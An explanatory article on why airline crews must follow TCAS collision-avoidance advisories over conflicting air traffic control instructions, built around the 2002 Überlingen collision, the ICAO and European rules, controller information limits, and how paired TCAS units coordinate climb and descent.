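# Why collision-avoidance advisories take precedence over air traffic controllers, and where that rule stops

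## What does the rule say, and which accident made it strict?

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to prevent mid-air collisions. It works independently of ground equipment. If another aircraft is about to come dangerously close, TCAS displays and announces an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Air traffic controllers also instruct pilots to climb and descend, and occasionally a controller's instruction is the opposite of the TCAS instruction. Pilots must then follow TCAS, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule became strict mainly because of a collision near the German town of Überlingen on 1 July 2002, in which one crew followed TCAS, the other followed the controller, and 71 people died.

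### Controllers, transponders and TCAS

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by radio. Watching the traffic on radar, the controller gives each flight a clearance, which is permission to fly a particular route at a particular height, and then amends it with instructions to turn, climb or descend. Crews must in principle obey. Cruising heights are given as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 360 is roughly 36,000 feet. The distance a controller must keep between two aircraft is called separation. In the airspace of the Überlingen collision, two aircraft at the same level normally had to stay 5 nautical miles apart, and aircraft closer than that needed 1,000 feet of height between them. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) gives these figures in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

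Much of what appears on the radar screen comes from a radio aboard each aircraft, the transponder, which replies to interrogations from a ground station. The simplest transponders (Mode A) send only a four-digit code, by which the controller recognises the flight. Mode C adds the aircraft's altitude, and Mode S adds a unique address for each aircraft and a channel for exchanging data. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, instructs pilots in its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2018) to keep a working transponder switched on throughout the flight, even where no ground radar uses it. The same document contains the international version of the rule on TCAS.

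TCAS also uses these transponders, interrogating nearby aircraft and listening for their replies. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. From a series of replies, TCAS works out how fast the other aircraft is approaching and how fast it is climbing or descending. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot issue an instruction to climb or descend to avoid one that reports no altitude.

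TCAS times its alerts by the closest point of approach, the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest to each other. Every second, it estimates the time left until that moment, essentially by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Above flight level 200, the two alerts start at 48 and 35 seconds if the predicted vertical gap is also too small. At lower altitudes, the warning times shrink to as little as 20 and 15 seconds. The Überlingen aircraft were closing at about 718 knots, according to the TCAS data. Their alerts came at 9.94 and 7.11 nautical miles, which works out to roughly 50 and 36 seconds before they collided.

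The earlier alert is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the symbol of the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they are not allowed to manoeuvre in response to this alert alone. ICAO restricts them because the displayed bearing is imprecise and pilots have difficulty judging from the display how fast the other aircraft is changing height. The controller's instructions still apply until a further alert comes. The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, advises a pilot in doubt after a traffic advisory to ask the controller before doing anything.

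If the aircraft keep converging, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The other aircraft's symbol turns red, a voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a green arc on the vertical speed indicator marks the rate to fly, normally 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS is designed to allow the crew five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which is gentle, a change of about a quarter of normal gravity. Some advisories require less, for instance only that the crew not climb. TCAS keeps calculating and may strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it or reverse it, but it never tells a crew to turn. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one crew receives an upward advisory and the other a downward one. Once the aircraft are moving apart, the voice announces "clear of conflict".

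TCAS is designed to prevent a collision, not to restore the controller's separation. According to ICAO, the vertical gap it aims for at the closest point ranges from 300 feet at low altitude to 700 feet above flight level 300, well below the controller's 1,000 feet. It can also raise an alarm when nobody has made a mistake. When an aircraft climbs fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, for a few seconds its path would take it through the other's level, and TCAS cannot account for the pilot's intention to level off. ICAO therefore advises pilots who know of traffic at the next level to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet.

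International standards call this kind of equipment ACAS II, and TCAS II is the familiar example. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) makes it compulsory in turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. Drones are exempt. Since an amendment of February 2025, operators may install either version 7.1 of the TCAS II software or a newer system, ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) treats these two and ACAS Xo, a variant of ACAS Xa, as the only systems that currently satisfy the mandate.

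### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening a Boeing 757 with two pilots and a load of cargo was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at flight level 360, on tracks that crossed at a right angle, and both were under the control of the centre in Zurich, on the same radio frequency. Each carried TCAS II, and the BFU found no sign that either unit malfunctioned. The orders reached the two cockpits in this sequence:

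| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller: descend to flight level 350, expedite |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb" |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller: descend to flight level 350, expedite |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it | |
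| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller took almost eight seconds to speak the first instruction to descend, so the Tupolev's crew heard the end of it just as they received a TCAS advisory to climb. The pilot was already pushing the nose down. The Boeing's crew received an advisory to descend, and two seconds later they switched off the autopilot and followed it. From then on both aircraft were descending, because the Tupolev's crew was following the controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

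When the controller repeated the instruction at 21:35:03, the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it and kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS advisory to descend faster and reached about 2,600 feet per minute. At 21:35:24, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft were then 1.54 nautical miles apart, with less than 100 feet of vertical separation, and were descending at almost the same rate.

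Equipment at the time did not send advisories to the ground automatically, so the controller could learn of one only if a crew reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew could not do so at first because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. They made their report 13 seconds before the collision. The controller therefore gave both instructions without knowing that TCAS had issued an advisory to either crew.

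### The wording in force that night

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against their advisory. It also listed the rules among the deeper causes, finding them incomplete and partly contradictory.

At the time, ICAO described TCAS in its operating procedures as a means to "assist" pilots. It added that nothing in the procedures should prevent captains from exercising "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict with other traffic. The BFU objected that this gave pilots a freedom that the design of TCAS cannot accommodate. It also found that the procedures did not cover what happened over Überlingen, where a crew received an advisory and a contrary instruction from the controller at the same time.

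Clearer language existed, but in places with less force. A note in ICAO's Annex 10 warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the BFU thought it badly placed because the annex consists mainly of technical specifications. In training objectives circulated in 1997, ICAO advised pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, gave the same advice in a 1998 leaflet, but neither aircraft came from a member country. A crew could find support for either course in the Tupolev's own flight manual. It prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory, yet it ranked the correct execution of controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument.

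Within two months of the accident, on 30 August 2002, ICAO sent its member states a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). It asked them to make sure that national rules and airline manuals stressed the need to follow the advisory and never manoeuvre against it, even if a controller issues a conflicting instruction. The BFU's report wrongly lists the letter among the documents published before the accident, although the training objectives attached to it were already five years old.

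ICAO's reasons for the letter included Überlingen, but it first cited a near-collision over Japan on 31 January 2001. Both aircraft in that incident were wide-bodied and carried ACAS II, and passengers and crew were injured. The report on the incident, published on 12 July 2002, had already recommended stronger ICAO wording on following an advisory that conflicts with a controller's instruction. The Überlingen collision, still under investigation, showed what could happen under the weaker wording.

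On 1 October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots, rather than just advise them, to "obey and follow" resolution advisories, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory, unless the situation was too dangerous to comply. In May 2004 it also asked for uniform and unambiguous rules. A paper for ICAO's eleventh Air Navigation Conference contained a chapter of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* that listed the strict duties almost as they stand today.

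The sentence about best judgement is still in ICAO's procedures as amended to November 2022, in the paragraph just before the strict duties. ICAO has even extended it, so that captains keep their full authority in choosing the best way to resolve a conflict "or avert a potential collision". The text that follows it changed after 2002. Where captains once had little more than a general appeal to judgement, they now have a specific order for responding to a collision-avoidance advisory. Taken literally, though, the general sentence still ranks above that order, because it provides that nothing in the procedures shall limit the captain's judgement.

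### The pilots' duties today

In Europe the duty is law as well as recommended procedure. It is in article 11014 of the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA), which the United Kingdom kept when it left the European Union. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's copy, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, matches ICAO's list of duties almost word for word, and it has no sentence about best judgement.

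The rule requires crews to fly with TCAS in the mode that produces resolution advisories, even before any conflict arises. They may switch to traffic advisories alone when an abnormal procedure or a loss of aircraft performance calls for it. An aircraft may fly with a defective unit only as its minimum equipment list permits, which in 2002 could be for up to ten days, according to the BFU.

When a resolution advisory comes, the pilots have these duties:

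- **Respond at once**, in the way the advisory indicates. The one exception is a response that would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. ICAO adds in a note that warnings of a stall, of windshear or of the ground take precedence over TCAS.
- **Follow the advisory against a controller's instruction.** The clause makes no distinction according to which came first, so a crew that has already begun to obey the controller must change course.
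- **Never manoeuvre in the opposite sense.** This is a separate duty, and the clause contains no exception of its own. A crew that cannot climb as the advisory demands has not thereby gained permission to descend.
- **Tell the controller** as soon as the workload allows, if the advisory requires a departure from the clearance.
- **Comply promptly with changes** to the advisory.
- **Deviate no more than necessary**, then return promptly to the clearance when the conflict is over and report the return.

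ICAO's note on the ban on opposite manoeuvres applies the ban to inaction too, so an aircraft already descending when TCAS calls for a climb violates it by continuing to descend. The Tupolev was in this situation at 21:34:56. Under the present rule, its crew would have had to stop descending and climb, even though the controller had begun ordering them to descend seven seconds earlier.

The Commission's equipment regulation still defines a resolution advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre". In 2004, the BFU criticised similar wording in German law because pilots could take a recommendation as something to consider rather than obey. The definition now does little harm because SERA.11014 obliges pilots to follow the advisory. The February 2025 amendment concerned the equipment aircraft must carry and did not weaken that obligation.

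Some newer aircraft can fly the advisory through the autopilot. Under ICAO's procedures, the crew must still tell the controller when they depart from their clearance and when they return to it.

### The controller's part

Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". This applies even if the controller disagrees with the manoeuvre or does not know the reason for it. The controller's remaining task is to pass on information about other traffic where that helps. The guidance page *ACAS* reminds controllers that the crew is busy and under stress at this point.

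The standard phrases are therefore short. A crew that leaves its clearance to follow an advisory reports "TCAS RA". If the controller gives an instruction that contradicts the advisory, the crew replies "unable, TCAS RA". The reply refuses the instruction and gives the reason, and the controller, who may not have known about the advisory, must then stop issuing instructions to that aircraft. At Überlingen, the time for such a reply would have been 21:35:03, when the controller repeated the order to descend. Pilots no longer need to state the direction of the manoeuvre, as they did under German practice in 2002 with "TCAS climb" and "TCAS descent".

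Controllers are normally responsible for separating all aircraft under their control. The rule also ends their responsibility for separating an aircraft from any others directly affected by its manoeuvre once it leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory or its pilot reports an advisory, whichever happens first. They remain responsible for the rest of the traffic. Under the 2002 wording, this responsibility ended only when the aircraft left its clearance.

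But the ban on instructions begins only with the pilot's report. The controller loses responsibility for the aircraft's separation when the manoeuvre starts, and may not know this until the report arrives. In the meantime, the controller may in good faith issue an instruction that contradicts an advisory. ICAO acknowledges this in a note and gives it as the reason crews should report promptly. The Boeing's crew reported about 21 seconds after switching off the autopilot, and the controller repeated the order to the Tupolev during that time. The controller then missed the report, and so remained unaware of having lost responsibility for the Boeing's separation.

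Once the crew reports "clear of conflict", the controller may give instructions again, but becomes responsible for separation only after a further exchange. Either the crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance and the controller acknowledges this, or the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance, the controller issues a different one, and the crew acknowledges that. Suppose an aircraft cleared to flight level 360 has descended 600 feet to avoid another, and its crew reports "clear of conflict" and begins to climb back. If the controller leaves the clearance unchanged, responsibility returns to the controller when the crew has reported level at 360 and the controller has acknowledged the report. If the controller instead clears the aircraft to flight level 350, responsibility returns as soon as the crew acknowledges the new level, even though the aircraft may still be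 several hundred feet from it.

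## What does the advisory know that the controller does not?

In the last half-minute before a collision, TCAS has fresher data than the controller, who often does not know that an advisory has been issued. This is one justification for giving TCAS precedence. Over a longer period, however, the controller has much information that TCAS does not use, so the rule cannot be justified simply by which of them knows more.

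### Airborne and ground data

Control centres have their own automatic alarm, the Short Term Conflict Alert. It uses the centre's surveillance data to warn the controller when two aircraft have lost their required separation or are about to. It does not propose a solution, so the controller has to find one and pass it to the crew. EUROCONTROL's guide compares this alarm with TCAS, and most of the comparison also applies to the controller, whose screen depends on the same kind of data.

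| | TCAS | Ground surveillance and controller |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Every second | Every 4 to 10 seconds |
| Altitude of the aircraft carrying the unit | To 1 foot | To 25 or 100 feet |
| Altitude of the other aircraft | To 25 or 100 feet | To 25 or 100 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Potentially poor | Good |
| Data sources for each aircraft's track | One | Often several |
| Route to the pilots | Voice and display in the cockpit | Spoken instruction, which the crew reads back |

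The update rate matters most when an aircraft starts to change height. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual rate in an advisory, loses 25 feet every second. If the controller's screen updates every 10 seconds, the aircraft can be 250 feet lower before the controller sees any sign of the descent. TCAS receives a new reply every second.

The 1-foot figure applies only to the aircraft carrying the TCAS unit, so the advantage in altitude is smaller than it first appears. For the other aircraft, TCAS and ground radar use the same transponder reports, which give altitude in steps of 25 feet, or 100 feet for about a quarter of the aircraft that Mode S radars pick up. TCAS estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed from the time between steps, so the estimate lags slightly behind the real movement.

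The crew reads a controller's instruction back, so the controller can check that they understood it. EUROCONTROL therefore rates the controller's communication as complete, but rates that of TCAS as limited because pilots cannot always report an advisory in time. Reading back takes time, however, while an advisory reaches the crew at once. Before the Überlingen collision, the crew's first acknowledgement came 18 seconds after the controller began to speak the first order.

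Ideally, the ground-based conflict alert comes before the resolution advisory. EUROCONTROL's *Review Of ACAS RA Downlink* (2003) gives nominal warning times of 90 to 120 seconds for the alert and 15 to 35 seconds for the advisory. The current guide sets a looser aim of an alert at least 30 seconds before the first advisory. But the alert sometimes comes after the advisory, for example when an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly. A controller who responds promptly to the alert may then be instructing a crew that is already following TCAS.

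### The Zurich control room

The radar image in Zurich updated every 12 seconds, slower than the range in EUROCONTROL's comparison. The two aircraft came 2.4 nautical miles closer between updates. The BFU later recommended updating the image at least every 8 seconds.

The controller began giving the first order to descend before any advisory existed, so the order could not have taken one into account. The BFU judged that the order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The controller's information was therefore good enough for that decision, late as it was. The Boeing's descent made the decision dangerous, and the controller had few ways of discovering it.

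The Boeing's crew had switched off the autopilot only five seconds before the controller repeated the order at 21:35:03. The radar image of 21:35:12 showed the Boeing at flight level 359, 100 feet low but still within tolerance. The image of 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision, was the first to show a clear descent, though elsewhere in its report the BFU says the controller could have recognised the descent from 21:35:12. Meanwhile, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at flight level 360, when by the BFU's account it was already down to 356. The controller also placed it at two o'clock, when it was on the other side, at ten o'clock.

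The centre's conflict alert sounded once, at 21:35:00, and nobody in the room heard it. Nobody there heard the Boeing crew's report of a "TCAS descent" either. The two pilots spoke over each other at the start, and the rest of the report coincided with a call from a delayed Airbus on a second frequency. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, concluded that the conflict was over and moved to the neighbouring workstation to deal with the Airbus.

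Much of this was specific to that night. One controller was covering two workstations, and technical work had disabled the visual conflict alert without the controller's knowledge. That alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received an alert at 21:33:24. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the direct lines. The Karlsruhe controllers had the necessary information but no authority over the aircraft, because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area.

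The BFU believes the controller could have resolved the conflict before TCAS became involved if the visual alert had been working. A faster radar image would have helped much less once TCAS had issued its advisories. It would have shown the Boeing's descent sooner, but not the reason for it. It also would not have shown the Tupolev's advisory to climb, because the crew neither followed it nor reported it.

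EUROCONTROL now gives controllers a way to act safely without this knowledge. If two aircraft are very close and no crew has reported an advisory, the controller should order a turn instead of a climb or descent. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so a turn does not contradict them. A crew following an advisory may be unable to turn at the same time and will put the advisory first. Over Überlingen, an order to turn would at least have left the Tupolev's crew free to climb.

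### Information missing from TCAS

TCAS does not use clearances in its calculations. The BFU describes the system as independent even of the aircraft's navigation equipment and the pilots. TCAS therefore takes no account of the route and levels the crew has entered in the flight-management computer, or of what the crew plans to do next. It may issue an advisory even if, for example, two crews have agreed to keep each other in sight while one climbs through the other's level. The controller's information about the other aircraft does not entitle the pilots to ignore that advisory.

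TCAS also has weak information about direction. It uses bearing to place symbols on the display and to suppress some unnecessary alerts, but not to generate an alert. It estimates the time to the closest point of approach as if the two aircraft were on a collision course, so it can issue an unnecessary advisory when they are going to pass well to one side of each other. The controller has a much better view of the horizontal situation and can often solve the problem minutes earlier with a small turn.

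TCAS does not detect an aircraft whose transponder sends only the four-digit Mode A code. TCAS II also does not track an aircraft that has no transponder and only broadcasts its position by ADS-B. The newer ACAS Xa can optionally issue traffic advisories about an aircraft with only ADS-B, but not resolution advisories. A controller may know of any of these aircraft from a flight plan or a radio call.

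Crowded airspace also reduces the range of TCAS. Nearby units limit their transmissions to avoid overloading one another's transponders, which can shrink the usual tracking range of 14 nautical miles to about 5. The crew gets no indication of this. Two aircraft closing as fast as those at Überlingen would cover 5 nautical miles in 25 seconds, although traffic near busy airports is normally slower.

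### Why TCAS does not use clearances

Engineers could in principle supply TCAS with clearances. They leave them out because TCAS is meant for cases where air traffic control has failed, and the clearance itself may be wrong.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to flight level 350, below another at 360. If TCAS relied on that clearance to predict the climb, it would issue no alert, even if the crew had misheard the level or set the wrong one and was climbing into the other aircraft. The controller may also have cleared both aircraft to the same level. Over Überlingen, both crews were flying at the level to which they had been cleared, so a system that relied on clearances would have repeated the controller's mistake instead of catching it.

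EUROCONTROL gives the same reason for keeping TCAS and the ground alarm separate: each can work when the other fails. Controllers must also give an aircraft with TCAS the same service as one without it, and may not rely on TCAS to separate traffic. The designers provided a link that would have let ground radars adjust the sensitivity of TCAS in particular areas, but nobody put it into operation, mainly because it was complex and there were no suitable radars or procedures for it.

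TCAS allows for pilots' intentions only indirectly. Above flight level 200, the time threshold in its altitude test falls from 35 to 25 seconds if the TCAS aircraft is flying level. This gives another aircraft climbing towards it time to show that it is levelling off. When one TCAS aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending, and they are still well separated, the first advisory tells both to level off, which the pilots probably intended to do anyway.

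Because TCAS works independently of controllers, its advisories can contradict their orders, as happened at Überlingen. TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb because the Boeing was lower, by only 25 or 50 feet. If TCAS had taken into account the controller's earlier order for the Tupolev to descend, it could have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, avoiding the contradiction. But it would then have needed a way to tell a good order from a bad one, in a situation that a controller's mistake had already produced.

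TCAS and the controller are not fully independent, because both use the altitude that the transponder reports. If that altitude is false, it misleads both.

### Sending the advisory to the controller

If the problem is that controllers do not know about advisories, the obvious remedy is to show controllers the advisories, a technique known as downlink. The idea predates the Überlingen accident, and TCAS equipment already had the necessary function, though it was not used for this purpose. After the accident, a European safety group made downlink a high priority, and in May 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO start developing it.

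When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, it passes the details to the aircraft's Mode S transponder, which sets a marker to show that an advisory is present. A ground radar detects the marker when its beam next sweeps past the aircraft, and extracts the details. Computers at the control centre then process them for display to the controller. TCAS also broadcasts the advisory by radio, without waiting for a radar. Older units repeat the broadcast every eight seconds and newer ones every second, but a centre needs a network of receivers to pick it up. Neither route carries traffic advisories.

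The 2003 review by EUROCONTROL estimated the delay between an advisory and its appearance on the screen:

| Route | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode S radar | 2.8 s | 6.8 s | 10.8 s |
| TCAS radio broadcast | 1.8 s | 4.8 s | 8.8 s |
| ADS-B | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 6.8 s |

These were technical estimates, since no full installation existed at the time. EUROCONTROL's current guide gives a delay of up to several seconds. By the time the advisory appears, TCAS may already have changed it.

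With the average Mode S delay, the advisories over Überlingen would have reached the screen at about 21:35:03, just as the controller began to repeat the order to descend. The controller would still have given the first order. Seeing the advisories might have prevented the second, depending on a second or two and on where the controller was looking. Even with the longest delay in the table, the advisories would have appeared on the screen 12 seconds before the Boeing's crew managed to report theirs.

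Some states, which EUROCONTROL does not list, have introduced the display. EUROCONTROL notes that some of their systems show whether the advisory is upward or downward, while others show only that there is one. Pilots must still report the advisory by radio. Elsewhere, little has changed since 2002. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) states that controllers typically know of advisories only "when, and if, pilots report them".

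The trials help to explain the slow progress. In November 2003, thirty controllers from ten European centres tried a display. Most saw clear benefits and expected it to reduce contradictory instructions, though that expectation is not a measured effect. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes a more controlled experiment, in which 12 controllers worked with and without a simplified display. The *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) describes a smaller one, with four controllers from approach units, that also varied whether the pilot reported promptly or late. That comparison matters because a display adds little if the crew reports at once.

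*Why display TCAS resolution advisories at controller working positions* (Licu, 2015) reviewed the studies and concluded that none had demonstrated convincing benefits. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, ran simulations at Langen in Germany. They confirmed that the display was feasible, but not which procedure worked best, how much safety the display added or what the screen should look like, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014). The simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories, so the researchers collected no quantitative results, and the simulations are weak evidence both for and against the display. Individual air traffic control providers have since examined the question themselves, including Belgium's Belgocontrol in *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017).

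ICAO has published no provisions for using downlink. EUROCONTROL reports this without giving a reason, but a likely one is that the trials were inconclusive and did not identify a procedure ICAO could adopt. The procedure would also have to cover a controller who sees an advisory on the screen but has heard nothing from the crew. That controller is still free to give instructions, because the ban on them begins only with the pilot's report. Over Überlingen, the screen would have shown an advisory to climb beside an aircraft that was descending. Silence would have left the crew flying the wrong way, but telling them to climb would have meant relaying an advisory that was several seconds old and might since have changed.

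### Precedence for an informed controller

A controller who could see every advisory would have a stronger case for overruling one. The best argument for overruling is that the controller may have noticed a third aircraft well before TCAS treats it as a threat. EUROCONTROL accepts that controllers have reason to worry about this, but replies that avoiding the immediate collision comes first, and that TCAS can handle several aircraft at once if the manoeuvre creates a new conflict.

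The controller would also be short of time. The average Mode S delay is 6.8 seconds, an instruction as long as the first one from Zurich takes eight, and the crew needs five to react. That adds up to almost 20 seconds, without any time for the controller to think. At high altitude, an advisory comes at most 35 seconds before the closest point of approach, which leaves about 15 seconds. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute covers 375 feet in that time, compared with 750 feet if the crew follows TCAS after five seconds. Below flight level 50, the warning is 20 seconds or less, so the controller's instruction would take effect at about the moment the aircraft passed each other, or later.

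Shorter phrases and a faster link would improve these figures, but they would do little to shorten the time a person needs to notice an alert, understand it and choose a manoeuvre. TCAS recalculates every second. The calculation applies to overruling an advisory that the crew has already received, not to acting before any advisory exists, as the Zurich controller did.

So the display is more useful for helping controllers hold back. A controller who knows of an advisory can avoid contradicting it and keep other traffic clear without needing precedence over TCAS. To replace the advisory with a better plan, the controller would have to contact the two crews one after the other, because only one person can speak on the frequency at a time, and both crews would have to stop following TCAS at the same moment.

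## Why must both aircraft follow the same source?

When two aircraft with TCAS both receive resolution advisories, the advisories form a single plan in which one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. A controller's instruction is part of a different plan. Either plan can keep the aircraft apart if both crews follow it, but if one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, both aircraft may go the same way, as they did over Überlingen.

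### How coordination works

Before a TCAS unit chooses the sense of an advisory (climb or descend), it checks for a message from the other aircraft's unit. If there is none, it predicts the vertical gap at the closest point of approach for a climb and for a descent, and normally selects the sense that gives the larger gap. It avoids sending its aircraft through the other's altitude if the alternative gives enough room.

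The unit then uses the Mode S transponder to send a restriction to the other aircraft. A unit that has selected a climb sends "do not pass above". The second unit complies by selecting the downward direction and sends back the matching restriction. Both units repeat their messages at least once a second while the advisories last. The messages settle only the direction, and each unit works out how fast its own aircraft needs to climb or descend.

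One unit usually detects the threat slightly before the other, so the second unit has a message from the first to comply with. In most encounters between two TCAS aircraft, only one crew receives an advisory. For instance, an aircraft climbing towards another in level flight tends to get its advisory first. If its crew responds promptly, the crew of the level aircraft normally gets none.

Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same sense. They break the tie using the 24-bit address that identifies each Mode S transponder. The unit with the lower address keeps its advisory, and the other reverses, possibly as soon as the next one-second cycle. The crew of the reversing aircraft then hears, for example, "descend, descend NOW", and should begin the new manoeuvre within two and a half seconds. This rule ensures that exactly one aircraft changes direction,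 but it doesn't consider which is better placed to climb.

Over Überlingen, the two aircraft received their advisories simultaneously, but the units had selected opposite vertical directions and needed no tie-break. If both had selected the same direction, the Boeing's unit would have reversed its advisory, because its address (894012 in hexadecimal) was higher than the Tupolev's (154F38).

EUROCONTROL considers the word "coordination" misleading because it suggests negotiation, when each unit merely makes an "announcement of intent". The message describes the advisory, but the pilots may not follow it. The other unit cannot determine in advance whether they will. It can only track their aircraft and adjust its own advisory if the gap does not grow.

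### Two plans and four outcomes

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level at the same height, 36 seconds from their closest point of approach, which was the interval between the advisories and the collision at Überlingen. TCAS instructs A to descend and B to climb. The controller has told B to descend and left A at its level. A crew that manoeuvres takes five seconds to react, then accelerates up or down at a quarter of normal gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second.

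A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second per second, so reaching that speed takes just over 3 seconds and moves the aircraft about 39 feet. In the remaining 28 seconds it covers another 700 feet. Each manoeuvre therefore moves an aircraft about 740 feet, and the vertical gap depends on which source each crew follows:

| | B follows TCAS and climbs | B follows the controller and descends |
|---|---|---|
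| **A follows TCAS and descends** | 1,470 feet | 0 feet |
| **A follows the controller and stays level** | 740 feet | 740 feet |

The gap is largest when both crews follow TCAS. In practice it would be smaller than 1,470 feet, because TCAS weakens an advisory to "level off" once the aircraft are far enough apart vertically. EUROCONTROL gives the target separation at this height as 600 feet (ICAO gives 700), and the two aircraft would be 600 feet apart after about 19 seconds.

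If both crews follow the controller, B passes 740 feet below A. That is less than the 1,000 feet the controller is supposed to maintain, but it is enough to prevent a collision. The gap disappears only when A follows TCAS and B follows the controller, even though each crew is correctly following a workable instruction. The opposite mixture is harmless here because the controller has moved only one aircraft. If the controller had also told A to climb, either mixture would leave no gap, because both aircraft would descend in one case and climb in the other.

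The figure of zero assumes that the two aircraft start to move at the same time, but each second of head start adds only 25 feet of separation.

Even occasional discretion is risky. Suppose each crew independently follows the controller with probability p and otherwise follows TCAS. In the table's example, the fatal combination occurs with probability p(1 − p). That is zero if crews always or never follow the controller, 9 per cent if they follow the controller one time in ten, and 25 per cent if they do so half the time. Real crews do not choose at random, so these are not accident rates, but they show why mixing the two rules is more dangerous than following either one consistently.

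The Boeing's commander could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. The BFU thinks the commander probably did not register what this meant, because the advisory came during the last second of the instruction and demanded immediate attention. Even understanding it would not necessarily have helped. The Boeing should stay level if the Tupolev's crew were going to obey the controller and descend if they were going to obey TCAS, but the commander had no way of knowing which they would do.

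Each crew needs to know what the other will do, and it can if both follow the same rule. Without one, a crew might stay level as a precaution, since the Tupolev will end up 740 feet away whichever way it goes. But the Tupolev's crew could reason the same way, and then neither aircraft would climb or descend. Following a shared rule can therefore be safer than letting each crew use its own judgement, even if that judgement is better than the rule in a particular case.

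The table alone would also allow a rule that put the controller first, as long as everyone followed it. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because crews under air traffic control always have a clearance. The Boeing's crew had received no order about the conflict, only permission to fly at flight level 360. If clearances outranked advisories, they would have had to stay at that level, and any crew whose controller had missed a conflict would also have to keep to its clearance. If only orders meant to resolve a conflict outranked advisories, each crew would need to know whether the controller had given such an order to the other aircraft. TCAS, by contrast, automatically passes the necessary message between the aircraft.

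### The altitudes over Überlingen

The BFU's report confirms that both plans would have worked. The Boeing's flight recorder showed an average altitude of 36,005 feet before the encounter, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. This is more than 740 feet because the Tupolev's crew started down without the five-second delay and mostly descended faster than 1,500 feet per minute.

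To assess the other plan, the BFU relied on three simulations by TCAS specialists from EUROCONTROL, using three data sources and two analysis tools. The specialists found that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The Boeing's crew responded sooner than the standard assumes but more gently, taking 12 seconds after switching off the autopilot to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If they had kept to that rate, the Boeing would have descended about 700 feet by the time the aircraft were closest, which is near the idealised figure.

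Peter Ladkin (2004) concludes in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* that the use of TCAS was a necessary cause of the collision. Without an advisory, the Boeing's crew would have had no reason to leave their level, and the Tupolev would have passed underneath. Ladkin puts the gap at about 600 feet, which does not match the BFU's altitudes, but his argument holds with either figure.

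The conclusion is correct, but it is not an argument against following TCAS in particular. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had climbed, so by the same test the Tupolev's descent was a necessary cause too. The collision happened only because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

### Why disobedience endangers the other aircraft

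A crew that ignores a coordinated advisory gives up its own protection and weakens that of the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL warns that the second aircraft may be worse off than if the first had carried no TCAS. A TCAS unit can advise either a climb or a descent when the other aircraft has no TCAS, but when the other aircraft has it, the unit must comply with the restriction it receives, even if the other crew is doing the opposite of what its own advisory says.

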